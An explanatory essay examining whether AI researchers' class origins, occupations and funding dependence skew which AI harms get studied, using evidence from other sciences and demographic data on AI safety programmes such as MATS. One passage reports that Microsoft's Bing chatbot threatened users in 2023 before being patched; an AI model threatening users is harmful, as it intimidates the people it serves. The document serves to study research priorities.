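# How the class position of researchers shapes which AI harms get prioritized

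## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in many ways. A hiring program may reject applicants because of their race. A company may replace its clerks with software. Some researchers expect that a future system could escape human control. Researchers, funders and governments cannot study or regulate every harm at once, so they have to choose. Some critics claim that the class position of the people choosing skews the choice. On this view, the people who study and regulate AI risk are mostly highly educated, well-paid professionals in rich countries. As a result, they attend to harms that could reach people like themselves, or that matter to whoever pays them, and overlook harms that fall mainly on poorer people.

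People both inside and outside the field have made versions of the claim. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, write that AI researchers "tend to have much more wealth and privilege" than most of the world, and that they tend to gain from new technology. They are describing AI researchers in general, most of whom do not study harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* focuses on those who do, and says that the people who feel AI's effects most directly, such as content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, have the least presence in AI safety. An opinion column at Silicon Canals makes the claim most bluntly, saying that safety "functions as a class position" at the top of the AI industry because the people who decide how much risk is acceptable have the least personal exposure to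 it.

Some people accept the description but don't see it as a fault. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the Transformer article, worries that a broader movement would drop extinction risk, which he thinks should be its central concern. It is also possible that researchers are privileged and harms to poor people go unstudied, but that the first doesn't cause the second.

### Three ways to measure class position

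Sociologists disagree about what class is. Wright (2009), in *Understanding Class*, sorted their accounts into three groups. The first starts from individual attributes, above all education, and the family background that produced them. The second, which goes back to Max Weber, starts from exclusion. On this account, a job pays well partly because licences, degrees and tuition fees keep other people out of it. The third, the Marxist account, starts from control over other people's labour. Wright, who worked in the Marxist tradition, concluded that each account describes a real mechanism and that researchers should combine them.

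Class position is, broadly, a person's place in the economic order. For people who work on AI, there are three practical ways to measure it.

Class origin is the occupation, income or education of a person's parents. The Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023) contains eight standard questions for measuring it in Britain, covering the respondent's type of school, eligibility for free school meals, parents' qualifications and the job of the household's main earner when the respondent was about 14. The Social Mobility Commission's *Explore our new guidance on data* calls the question about the main earner's job the best measure of background.

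Present occupation and income describe a person's current class position. British statisticians use a scale that combines occupation with the autonomy of the role and the size of the employer, as *Technical annex B* explains.

Dependence on an employer or funder means that the employer or funder can stop the work. There is no comparable standard question for measuring it, but an investigator could look at how much of a group's budget comes from one source or how long its contracts run. Dependence is different from low pay. Wright noted that highly educated professionals control scarce skills, which gives them considerable autonomy even though they own no factory or firm. How much autonomy a particular AI researcher has is a factual question.

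The three measures can give different results for the same person. Maria, an invented researcher, is the daughter of a delivery driver and an office cleaner, neither of whom finished school. She has a doctorate in computer science and earns $190,000 a year testing language models at a nonprofit. A single foundation supplies nine-tenths of the nonprofit's budget and decides each spring whether to renew the funding. Maria is working class by origin, near the top of the distribution by occupation and income, and in a weak position by dependence, since one decision at the foundation could end her job.

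If class origin shapes her priorities, she should be quicker than her colleagues to spot harms to drivers and cleaners. If her present occupation does, she should worry more about the automation of programming. If her dependence on the foundation does, she will study what it wants, regardless of her upbringing or salary. We could not distinguish between these possibilities with a survey that covered only her salary.

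### Gender, race and nationality as stand-ins

Gender, race and nationality are distinct from class, but they greatly affect who ends up in which class. Wright gives the examples of colour bars, which kept Black Americans out of many jobs until the 1960s, and marriage bars, which did the same to women in most rich countries until well into the twentieth century. These rules decided who could enter a privileged position, but they did not make it privileged. Citizenship works in a similar way. Wright imagines the United States letting in anyone with a medical, engineering or computer-science degree. Americans with those degrees would earn less, even though their skills had not changed.

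Studies of AI research use these categories as stand-ins for class largely because the data is easier to get. An author's country is usually clear from the university or company named on the paper. Papers don't list parents' occupations, and the Government Statistical Service acknowledges that social surveys have seldom asked about them. Critics' arguments reflect this gap in the data. Casper and colleagues cite sources for the ethnicity, language and gender of AI researchers, but none for their wealth. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, uses country where other versions of the claim use class, arguing that the dominant discussion of AI safety mainly serves institutions in high-income nations and often favours "abstract future scenarios" over present harms.

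Using country as a stand-in for class origin would misclassify both a banker's daughter in Lagos and a miner's son in London. Okolo counts socioeconomically disadvantaged people in rich Western countries among those AI harms disproportionately. So when women or African researchers have different priorities, that is some evidence that experience affects research, but much weaker evidence about class.

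### Three communities

AI safety is the research community that began by studying catastrophic and loss-of-control risks from advanced AI and still centres on them. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

AI ethics is the research community that focuses on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and on accountability for them. It includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers aim to put the people most affected by technology at the centre of their work. They describe their research as reflecting "our lived experiences", so they treat a researcher's background as an asset.

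The AI policy community consists of the officials, legislative staff, think tanks and company teams who turn research into rules. It includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

The term "AI safety" can be confusing because it can also mean preventing any harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should adopt this broad meaning, which would include bias, privacy and economic harms. It shows that in practice many researchers and organisations restrict the term to catastrophic risks from future systems. Where the field draws its boundary affects who reads whom and which experts are heard in policy discussions. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, Oladimeji writes that when he tells people he leads AI safety work in Nigeria, they usually pause politely, which he takes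 to mean they are wondering whether that is really AI safety.

The ethics and safety communities do overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified 3,550 papers by title and abstract. Both groups wrote about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though software that manages people at work appeared almost only in ethics papers, and AI systems that improve themselves almost only in safety papers. Safety abstracts have also grown more like ethics abstracts, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

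Any simple version of the class claim can't easily explain this division. People who publish on AI ethics are mostly professionals too, so the two communities should have similar priorities if present occupation determined what researchers care about.

### What "prioritised" can mean

To say that a field prioritises a harm is vague without a measure of priority. The easiest measure is the number of papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers and found that AI safety rose from 0.5% of them in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Another measure is money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. In the same year DAIR received a grant of $800,000 for 22 months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research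 Institute*. Other measures are the number of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do, and the number of rules, meaning company policies and laws that name a harm and require someone to act on it. These measures can give different results, since a harm may be the subject of many conference papers for years without appearing in a statute.

Saying that a harm gets "too little attention" implies a comparison with the right amount, so counting alone is not enough. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that AI developers and researchers describe with the harms recorded in news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up over 44% of the risks that developers described and 27% of recorded harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks that researchers described and 4% of recorded harms.

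Compared with news databases, researchers appear to give economic harm more than its share of attention, which seems to count against the critics. But these databases record incidents, such as a chatbot insulting a customer. They usually leave out a slow fall in wages across an occupation, and they cannot include an event that has never happened, such as human extinction. Against a different baseline, such as what low-paid workers say they want studied, the same research could look badly skewed.

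### How class could act

If class position affects which harms get priority, it plausibly does so by influencing who enters the field, which then influences which harms researchers notice, then what funders support, then what researchers measure, and finally what becomes a rule.

If few researchers in the field have worked in a warehouse or have relatives who do, the injuries caused by software that sets the pace of work there may not occur to anyone as a research topic. Standpoint theory, a view in the philosophy of science, holds that social position affects what a person can know in this way. Even if someone proposes a study, a funder has to pay for it. If none will, the study becomes part of what sociologists call undone science, the research that affected groups want and nobody carries out. If the study is funded, the researchers still need a way to measure the harm, perhaps from injury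 records that belong to the warehouse company. If the study fails at any of these stages, a regulator who wants evidence before acting won't have the data it would have produced.

Small effects at each step could add up to a large one, but the effect could also disappear along the way. A warehouse union, for example, may bypass research and take its complaint straight to a legislator. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. Silva argues that AI companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that those evaluations shape which research can get funded and published. A rule made at the end of one round would then affect who enters the next.

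### Six explanations

Three of the proposed explanations involve class, and each uses a different measure of it. The self-interest explanation is based on present occupation and holds that researchers worry about what might happen to people in jobs like theirs. Kate Crawford's and Stephen Cave's arguments about fear of superintelligence broadly fit this explanation. The limited-experience explanation is based on class origin and doesn't require researchers to be selfish. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) notes that harms to marginalised groups may be completely unfamiliar to privileged people, for example when an image classifier puts someone in a social group to which they do not belong. The third explanation, employer or funder interest, is based on researchers' dependence on those organisations. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023,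 the company patched it but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not use whatever its engineers had learned.

The other three explanations don't depend on class. Methodological convenience means studying what is easy to specify, measure and check. In an example from Casper and colleagues, developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but the same model will often go on expressing subtler biases in the words and concepts it associates with that group, and these are harder to detect. If the open kind gets more attention, the class of the victims cannot be the reason, because both kinds target the same group. Order of capability means that people worry about what AI can already do, or seems about to do. AI learned to write passable text before it learned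 to clean a hotel room, so people discussed the harm to writers before the harm to cleaners.

Major funders of AI safety use cause prioritisation, a deliberate method of choosing problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how much can be done about them. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* presents the method as a remedy for the habit of giving to familiar causes, such as cancer research after a relative's diagnosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, so tuberculosis is more neglected by this measure.

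The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turns such comparisons into scores. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a scale on which every two points represent a factor of ten. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on combating factory farming, so factory farming is more than 1,000 times as neglected, which is worth over six points. Gaps this large are common. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 the method put risks from AI over a thousand times ahead of health in developing countries.

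Risks from advanced AI lead the current list at 80,000 Hours, which has no main entry for job loss. The organisation says its ranking depends most on these beliefs: that AI able to match people across most tasks may arrive soon, that extinction-level risks deserve special weight, that future generations matter, and that problems are worth working on even when success is very uncertain. Without these beliefs, AI would stand out less and global health would move up. Someone who dropped only the concern for future generations and animals, but still expected such AI by 2030, would plausibly keep AI at the top because of the danger to people alive today.

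None of those beliefs is about class. Still, a person has to estimate each quantity and decide where one problem ends and another begins, and 80,000 Hours warns that redefining a problem can make it look more or less pressing. It also says it relies mainly on researchers and advisers who work on AI, existential risk and effective altruism, the movement that developed this style of reasoning. If those people overlook the same thing, the calculation will not correct for it.

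| Explanation | What drives attention | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Threats to the researchers' own class | Attention jumps when a harm reaches professionals, even if poorer workers met the same harm years earlier |
| Limited experience | What researchers have met in their own lives | Attention rises when people who know the harm first-hand join the field, although nobody's interests or funding have changed |
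| Employer or funder interest | What the payer wants or fears | Researchers change topics when they change payers, and avoid harms that are costly to the payer even when they know about them |
| Cause prioritisation | Estimates of scale, neglect and tractability | Attention falls when other people crowd into a problem, and researchers from different classes who share assumptions choose alike |
| Methodological convenience | Ease of measurement | Among harms to the same group, the measurable ones get more study, and a new dataset or test brings a burst of papers |
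| Order of capability | What AI can do first | Attention follows the date at which AI can do a task, whoever does that task for a living |

Several of these explanations could be true together, and some of the most familiar facts fit more than one. Either self-interest or the order in which AI gained capabilities would produce a surge of concern about office jobs after chatbots became able to write. Cases in which AI reached poorer people first, as when governments automated decisions about welfare benefits, help distinguish the two. Researchers should have taken up those cases promptly if their attention followed capability, but slowly if it followed self-interest.

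## Evidence from other sciences that background steers research

The claim that class skews AI research assumes that researchers mostly come from comfortable backgrounds and that this changes what they study. The second assumption is much harder to check because data on researchers' class origins are scarce. The most direct evidence comes from economists who used old census records to find out what American professors' fathers did for a living.

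### Professors and their fathers

*Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024) uses staff lists from nearly every American university that granted doctorates, for six years between 1900 and 1969. The team looked up each academic in a census from about the same time, then in a childhood census that gave the father's occupation. For example, George Beadle, a biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, is on Stanford's list for 1938. The 1940 census lists him as teaching biology in Palo Alto, and the 1910 census lists him at age six, living with his father, a farmer. American censuses did not ask about income before 1940, so the team estimated each father's income from his occupation, state, age and race, and ranked him against the fathers of other children born in the same year.

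The procedure worked for 46,139 academics. Fewer than 5% of them had fathers in the bottom fifth by income, and about half had fathers in the top fifth. These shares hardly differed between academics born before 1870 and those born after 1920, even though average schooling rose by three years over that period. Lawyers and doctors also came disproportionately from well-off families, but a larger share of each group than of academics came from the bottom fifth.

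A father's occupation also predicted his child's discipline. Farmers' children made up 23% of all academics but 56% of agricultural scientists. To check that they had not just picked striking examples, Abramitzky and colleagues used a language model to match each father's occupation to the discipline closest in meaning. On average, children appeared in the discipline matched to their father's occupation about 3.3 times as often as expected by chance. They appeared in other disciplines about as often as expected.

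These figures record researchers' disciplines, not their topics. A farmer's son who becomes an agricultural scientist would count the same way whether he studied how to protect farm labourers or how to replace them.

The team also used a measure closer to the content of research. In six sciences (medicine, biology, biochemistry, chemistry, physics and mathematics), they counted papers whose titles contained a word that no earlier title in a large database had used. One such word was "microbeam", from the work of Raymond Zirkle, who grew up on an Oklahoma farm and studied how radiation affects living cells. Scientists whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income published 17% more of these papers than scientists whose fathers were at the 75th. Such papers were rare, so the difference comes to one extra paper for every twenty scientists over roughly a decade.

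Scientists from poorer homes also got less recognition. Their papers received fewer citations, and scientists with fathers at the 75th percentile were about 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize than those with fathers at the 25th. The gap in nominations remained when Abramitzky and colleagues compared scientists with similar publication and citation records.

These results fit the limited-experience explanation, that people who grew up differently notice different things, but they could also reflect a selection effect. If poor children needed unusual ability or an unusual appetite for risk to become professors, the few who succeeded would be more original than their colleagues regardless of what they had seen growing up. Scientists from poorer homes were more likely to publish nothing, and probably also more likely to be among the most productive 1%, as we would expect of people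 who take risks. We also can't tell from a new word in a chemistry title whether the research helped anyone poor.

There are other reasons for caution. The lists stop in 1969, when computer science barely existed as a discipline. The team could trace only 29% of the people listed, although those they traced did not seem to come from systematically better or worse departments. The class mix also varied by field. About 60% of academics in the humanities had fathers in the top fifth, compared with about 40% in mathematics and economics, so a technical field such as AI might be less exclusive than academia as a whole.

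### Founders and their customers

Sales data show who uses the products of inventors and company founders, which gives studies of these groups an advantage over studies of professors. *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) linked founders' family backgrounds to the incomes of the households that buy from their industries. In the United States, founders from the richest fifth of families worked in industries where the share of sales going to households earning over $100,000 was about 4% higher, in relative terms, than for founders from the poorest fifth. The Finnish figure was almost the same.

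A 4% difference is small, but it is probably an underestimate because it only captures differences between industries. The founders of a discount grocer and a luxury grocer would count as the same. The American estimate also rests on just 275 entrepreneurs. The Finnish data cover about 99,000, but such results can be fragile there too. A related measure, of how much an industry depends on richer customers, was linked to parents' income, but the link shrank by about nine-tenths when the economists left out farming, which farmers' children often enter and which sells to people of all incomes.

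Einiö and colleagues also have better evidence about cause, from 51,186 Finnish college students who later ran businesses. Students who start the same course at the same college in successive years have slightly different classmates, largely by chance. Students from families with above-median incomes were more likely to go into industries that sell necessities if they had studied with poorer classmates. For students from below-median families, classmates' family income made no detectable difference. The economists suggest that poorer students already knew how rich people live, for example from the media, whereas richer students had more to learn.

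Having poorer classmates did not change what these founders earned, so money does not seem to explain their choice of industry. This supports limited experience over self-interest as the explanation, at least among entrepreneurs. But classmates had a tiny effect on that choice. A typical difference in classmates' family income moved the founders from richer homes by about 3% of the usual variation between industries. *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025), by the same economists, estimates that college classmates account for only about a quarter of inventors' tendency to make products for their own gender.

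### What happens after the PhD

People from working-class homes who enter a field may still not end up where its agenda is set. Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026), in *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, used a large American survey of people with doctorates in the sciences and social sciences, covering 1993 to 2021. They compared people whose parents had no four-year degree with people who had a parent with a graduate degree, such as one in law or medicine. They left academics' children out of this comparison because those children might have inside knowledge of universities, and they adjusted for the field and university of each person's PhD.

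The two groups were equally likely to get tenure, a permanent academic post. But among tenured professors, those whose parents had no degree were 10% less likely to work at a university in the top category for research activity, and earned 3% less. Differences in research output explained at most two-fifths of the gap in the rank of their universities. Among academics in the same field at the same university with similar publication records, those whose parents had no degree were 18% less likely to win a grant from the National Science Foundation, a major public funder.

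Stansbury and Rodriguez found that neither a preference for living near home nor tighter family finances explained the gap. They think the likely causes are weaker professional networks and unfamiliarity with academic manners. In their own survey of over 2,000 academics, a biologist described a "dress code and speaking code that is difficult to learn" for anyone not raised with it. Only 12% of the people they contacted replied, and academics with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. However, the statistical gaps don't depend on that survey. There was also a smaller pay gap among PhDs who worked in industry, and it widened over their careers.

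Stansbury and Rodriguez give a reason why recruitment alone might change research priorities less than reformers hope. Professors at the most research-intensive universities run the larger laboratories and train many of the next generation of researchers. Someone from a working-class home who has a new idea about which problems matter is less likely than a classmate with the same doctorate to be in a position to build a field around it. Stansbury and Rodriguez did not look at what anyone studied, so their work cannot show whether class origin affects topics.

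### Women's health and the topics of minority researchers

There is much more research on gender and race than on class, and it directly measures which topics researchers study. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to classify American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 by whether they focused on women's or men's health needs. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams.

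In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that if men and women had been equally represented among inventors, medicine as a whole would have had 12% more inventions focused on women, or about 6,500 more over the period. That is less than 35% because men would still have produced half the patents, and men sometimes work on women's health. The gap was also narrower in published research, where women's discoveries were 12% more likely than men's to benefit women.

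The gap in patenting also narrowed over time. Einiö and colleagues found no such narrowing across the wider economy, where female inventors' tendency to work in industries with more female customers hardly changed between 1984 and 2014. The patenting gap may have narrowed because funders increasingly paid for research on women's health, an explanation Einiö and colleagues credit to Koning's team. If so, funding can lead researchers to study problems they have never had themselves.

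Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, studied authors' race and gender together across 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019. They inferred gender mostly from first names. For race, they used census data on surnames to give each author a probability of belonging to each group, because many Black and white Americans share surnames. They used software to sort articles in health and the social sciences into several hundred topics.

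Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial discrimination and African American culture, Latino authors about immigrants and political identity, and women about nursing, pregnancy and gender-based violence. White authors were spread most evenly across topics, partly because they were the majority. Topics with many white and Asian men generally received more citations.

Kozlowski and colleagues also estimated that if researchers publishing over the previous 40 years had matched the American population, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health. The estimate is coarse, as they acknowledge. It assumes that the missing researchers would have chosen the same topics as the members of their groups who did become researchers. It also doesn't separate race from class. A Black researcher who studies public health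 may also have grown up poor, and Kozlowski and colleagues note that their data don't include socioeconomic status.

### Topic choice and money at the NIH

Researchers' choice of topic can affect whether they get funded, as it has at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. In the early 2000s, the NIH funded 17.1% of new applications led by Black scientists and 29.3% of those led by white scientists, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*. Hoppe and colleagues (2019) examined later applications for the same type of grant and found that topic choice accounted for over 20% of the gap. *Steps towards equity in research* reports that Black applicants more often proposed work on subjects such as community and population health, and that those proposals were less likely to be funded. This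 raised the suspicion that reviewers looked down on these subjects.

*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Half of Black scientists' applications were on just 15 of the 148 topics. Reviewers chose 47% of proposals on these topics for full discussion, compared with 46% of other proposals, and gave the two groups nearly identical scores. Yet the NIH funded 8.2% of proposals on these topics and 8.8% of the others.

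The difference came mainly from the NIH's structure. The NIH consists of institutes with separate budgets, and each application goes to the institute whose mission it fits. Black scientists submitted fewer than 1% of the applications to the National Eye Institute, which funded 15.5% of all the applications it received. They submitted nearly 15% of the applications to the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, which funded 6.2%.

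Lauer worked at the NIH and had helped write the paper by Hoppe and colleagues, so he was revising his own earlier suggestion, but in a direction that suited his employer's reviewers. The reanalysis is still persuasive about where the gap arises, but topics still matter. In 2015 the minority health institute had a budget of $269 million, well under half of the eye institute's, and that was a decision about priorities even if no reviewer had any part in it. Similarly, AI research on harms to low-paid workers could lose out because little money is set aside for it, even if everyone who assesses proposals is fair.

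### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is one of several accounts by philosophers and sociologists of how social position affects science. The philosopher Sandra Harding defended it in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). According to the theory, people at the bottom of a social order can often see things about it that people at the top miss. For example, a cleaner has to understand how the office works and what her employer wants, while the employer can get by without knowing much about cleaning. Harding thought that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their situation, and that hardship alone doesn't automatically produce insight. Outsiders can learn from a standpoint by starting their research from the lives of people at the bottom.

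She also argued that ordinary scientific checks miss assumptions that everyone in a field shares. Researchers who repeat a colleague's work will probably catch an odd assumption if only that colleague made it, but not if they all make it too. She proposed examining researchers' shared background beliefs as critically as their data, an approach she called strong objectivity.

Critics ask why we should trust the view from the bottom more than any other if social position makes everyone's view partial. Defenders usually reply that the advantage is limited to particular subjects, and that we can test it case by case. A warehouse worker knows what the pace of work does to her back, but she can't see the scheduling software's code or compare injury rates across a hundred warehouses. The Finnish students provide one such test. Knowing poorer people changed what richer students went on to do, but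 poorer students showed no visible change from knowing richer people. This fits the theory rather well, and it also fits Harding's view that outsiders can learn.

### Interests and the history of statistics

The sociologist of science Donald MacKenzie argued in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981) that class interests had influenced the mathematics of statistics as well as the choice of subject. Several founders of modern statistics, including Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, were eugenicists who believed that ability was largely inherited and wanted the able to have more children. MacKenzie argued that eugenics suited the professional middle class, whose standing depended on mental skill and credentials, because it implied that their natural ability made them deserve their position.

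MacKenzie's best-known example is a dispute between Pearson and his former assistant, George Udny Yule, over how to measure the association between two characteristics that come in categories, such as whether someone was vaccinated and whether they survived smallpox. Pearson's method assumed that each set of categories reflected an underlying continuous scale with a bell-shaped distribution. This let him compare the inheritance of mental traits, which he could only sort into categories, with the inheritance of height, which he could measure. Yule, who had no eugenic programme to serve, preferred a simpler coefficient without that assumption, objecting that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. MacKenzie concluded that Pearson's commitment to eugenics helps explain why he defended his method.

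Steve Woolgar, another sociologist, objected in the same year that explanations of this kind are too easy to produce. Historians can't observe a class interest directly, so they infer it, often from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and another historian could infer a different interest from the same behaviour. Yule was also a professional, but he disagreed with Pearson. MacKenzie could answer that he was explaining why a research programme appealed to a class, which allows for individual exceptions, but an explanation becomes harder to test as it allows more exceptions.

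The objection applies to arguments about AI. A critic can say that researchers who worry about automated programming are protecting their own jobs, and that those who don't worry about it own shares in AI companies. An explanation based on researchers' interests isn't very useful unless it makes a prediction about their behavior that could turn out to be wrong.

### Undone science

In *Undone Science* (2010), Scott Frickel, David Hess and several other sociologists examined research that people outside science had asked for and could not get. In one case, residents near oil refineries used cheap bucket samplers to collect a few minutes' worth of air when the smell was at its worst. Regulators had little to compare the samples with, because their health standards were for average pollution over much longer periods. The residents wanted to know how short bursts of pollution affected them, but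 scientists had not done that research.

This approach improves on interest explanations because it doesn't require anyone to guess at researchers' motives. But the number of studies that nobody has done is infinite, and most are missing for good reasons, such as being impossible or pointless. Frickel and Hess therefore concentrate on research that social movements and other civic groups have demanded. As a result, they can most easily find gaps that affect people with an organisation to speak for them. Content moderators whose contracts forbid them to discuss their work might need research just as badly without any group demanding it.

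### How large an effect to expect in AI

None of these studies measured AI researchers, but they allow a rough calculation. Suppose a share p of a field's researchers come from working-class homes, and these researchers are 1 + d times as likely as their colleagues to study a given harm. The field's attention to that harm is then proportional to 1 + pd. If the share rises from p to q, attention grows by a factor of (1 + qd)/(1 + pd).

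Suppose 10% of AI researchers come from working-class homes, and a representative field would have 40%. Both figures are invented. If class made as much difference as gender does in medical patents, researchers from working-class homes would pay 35% more attention to the harm than other researchers, and a representative field would pay about 10% more attention to it than the current field does. With the 17% from the study of new scientific terms instead, the field's increase would be about 5%.

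Effects of that size would be worth having, but they are far too small to explain the biggest shifts in AI research. By Silva's count, the share of conference papers on AI safety grew almost thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025. Researchers' class origins cannot have changed nearly that fast, so something else, such as new capabilities or new funding, must have caused most of the growth.

The calculation may be too low. It averages across established subjects, which can hide the cases that matter most, where a subject barely exists until someone with the right experience takes it up. AI research is also young, and a handful of companies and funders have much influence over it, so the backgrounds of a few dozen people might matter more than they would in a discipline with thousands of independent professors. Class origin is also only one of the three measures of class position. The studies of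 professors and inventors provide little evidence about what happens when a researcher's salary depends on the company whose products she is testing.

There is also good reason to think that this evidence overstates the effect of class. Most of the evidence on choice of research topic concerns gender and race, and a woman who becomes a medical researcher can still get endometriosis. Someone who grew up in a cleaner's family and now has a doctorate in computer science no longer faces a cleaner's risks. She may remember them, or have a mother who still faces them, but we don't know how long that will influence her choice of research, especially if she works among colleagues who have never known a cleaner.

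## Who works on AI risk and how they get in

Surveys of people who work on AI risk report respondents' age, gender and education but not their parents' jobs, so they don't show how many come from families like that. The most detailed recent data come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), an AI safety fellowship that matches about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors.

### Gender, education and country

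AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women almost nine to one in a 2024 survey of about 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Most of the researchers were under 30. AE Studio, a software company that does some alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who didn't read those forums probably missed the survey, so the ratio is only approximate.

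MATS was also mostly male in winter 2023–24, with four male fellows for every female fellow and twelve male mentors for every female mentor. That cohort had 4.6 male applicants for every female applicant, and the next had 2.6. By summer 2026 the ratio was 2.1, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* The table shows how many men and women applied to the last four cohorts in that analysis, and what share of them met the mentors' standard (MATS had to estimate this share for the first two of the four).

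| Cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Men meeting the standard | Women meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 126 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 597 | 228 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 484 | 205 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in two, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the imbalance therefore seems to arise before people apply. MATS has no gender data for over a third of the summer 2026 applicants, so even the latest ratio could be somewhat off.

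Applicants to MATS are highly educated. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share at doctoral level rising from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, with only 2% never having been to college. The doctoral share falls to 8% in summer 2026, but that cohort's figures add up to only 75%, so missing answers probably explain much of the drop. These are the only figures that could support the trend towards fewer formal credentials described in the accompanying commentary.

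Two other surveys cover groups from which AI safety recruits. One is a 2024 survey of members of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the field's early talent and money. Of the 2,078 respondents, 69% were men and 75% were white. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200, and almost 30% had attended one in the top 25. The survey did not ask about income, but when a reader suggested adding a question about it, the organisers agreed that it would be interesting.

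LessWrong's 2024 survey had only 279 respondents, most of whom did not work on AI. About half lived in the United States, and India was the only country in the Global South with at least three respondents. Well over half worked or studied in computing. Eight people described themselves as independently wealthy, and eight taught at universities.

### Parents with PhDs

None of these surveys reports the occupations or education of respondents' parents. The LessWrong survey did ask about the religion of respondents' families.

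The nearest substitute is *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 7,204 American professors in eight disciplines about their parents' education. In computer science, 26% had at least one parent with a PhD, compared with 22% across all eight disciplines. Around the time these professors were born, only 0.9% of American adults had a PhD. Comparing the professors' figures directly with this one overstates the gap somewhat, because each professor has two parents who might hold a PhD. Allowing for this, Morgan and colleagues estimate that professors in general are 12 to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD.

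It is hard to say whether AI safety researchers are more or less privileged than computer science professors. Many AI safety researchers never needed a doctorate. Only 13% of MATS fellows in summer 2023 had one, and people without doctorates are less likely to have a parent with one. But AI safety recruits heavily from prestigious universities, where professors are nearly twice as likely to have a parent with a PhD. A parent's education is also only a rough guide to family money, though the professors tended to grow up in areas where the median household income was about 24% higher than in the country as a whole.

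Gender is a poor stand-in for class. In the same survey, 25% of female professors had a parent with a PhD, compared with 21% of male professors. If the same is true in AI safety, recruiting more women could make the field slightly more privileged by class origin.

### From the first blog post to the first job

AI safety grew up largely outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes four ways the field developed and spread its ideas: online communities (careers advice and forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In principle, someone with no degree could take part in all four. But a competition pays only the winners, so it suits people who can afford to work unpaid.

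University groups introduce many people to these ideas. The effective altruism survey suggests that its respondents attended such prestigious universities partly because the movement did more outreach there. That gives an advantage to students who have already got into Oxford or Harvard. Free online writing reaches a wider audience. Respondents most often found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose other work gave rise to modern alignment research.

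Free online courses also help people who can't pay fees or move to another city, but they may not help an application much. MATS asked applicants what kinds of AI safety activity they had done, including courses and research programmes. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds an applicant had done hardly predicted whether any mentor would shortlist them. Given one applicant who was shortlisted and one who wasn't, someone using that number to guess which was which would be right about 53% of the time.

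Applicants' beliefs about risk predicted success better. MATS asks them to rank a set of AI risks and scores each ranking by how closely it matches a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS calls the question a "cheap and effective screen" and uses it to help judge whether people want to work on AI safety for the right reasons.

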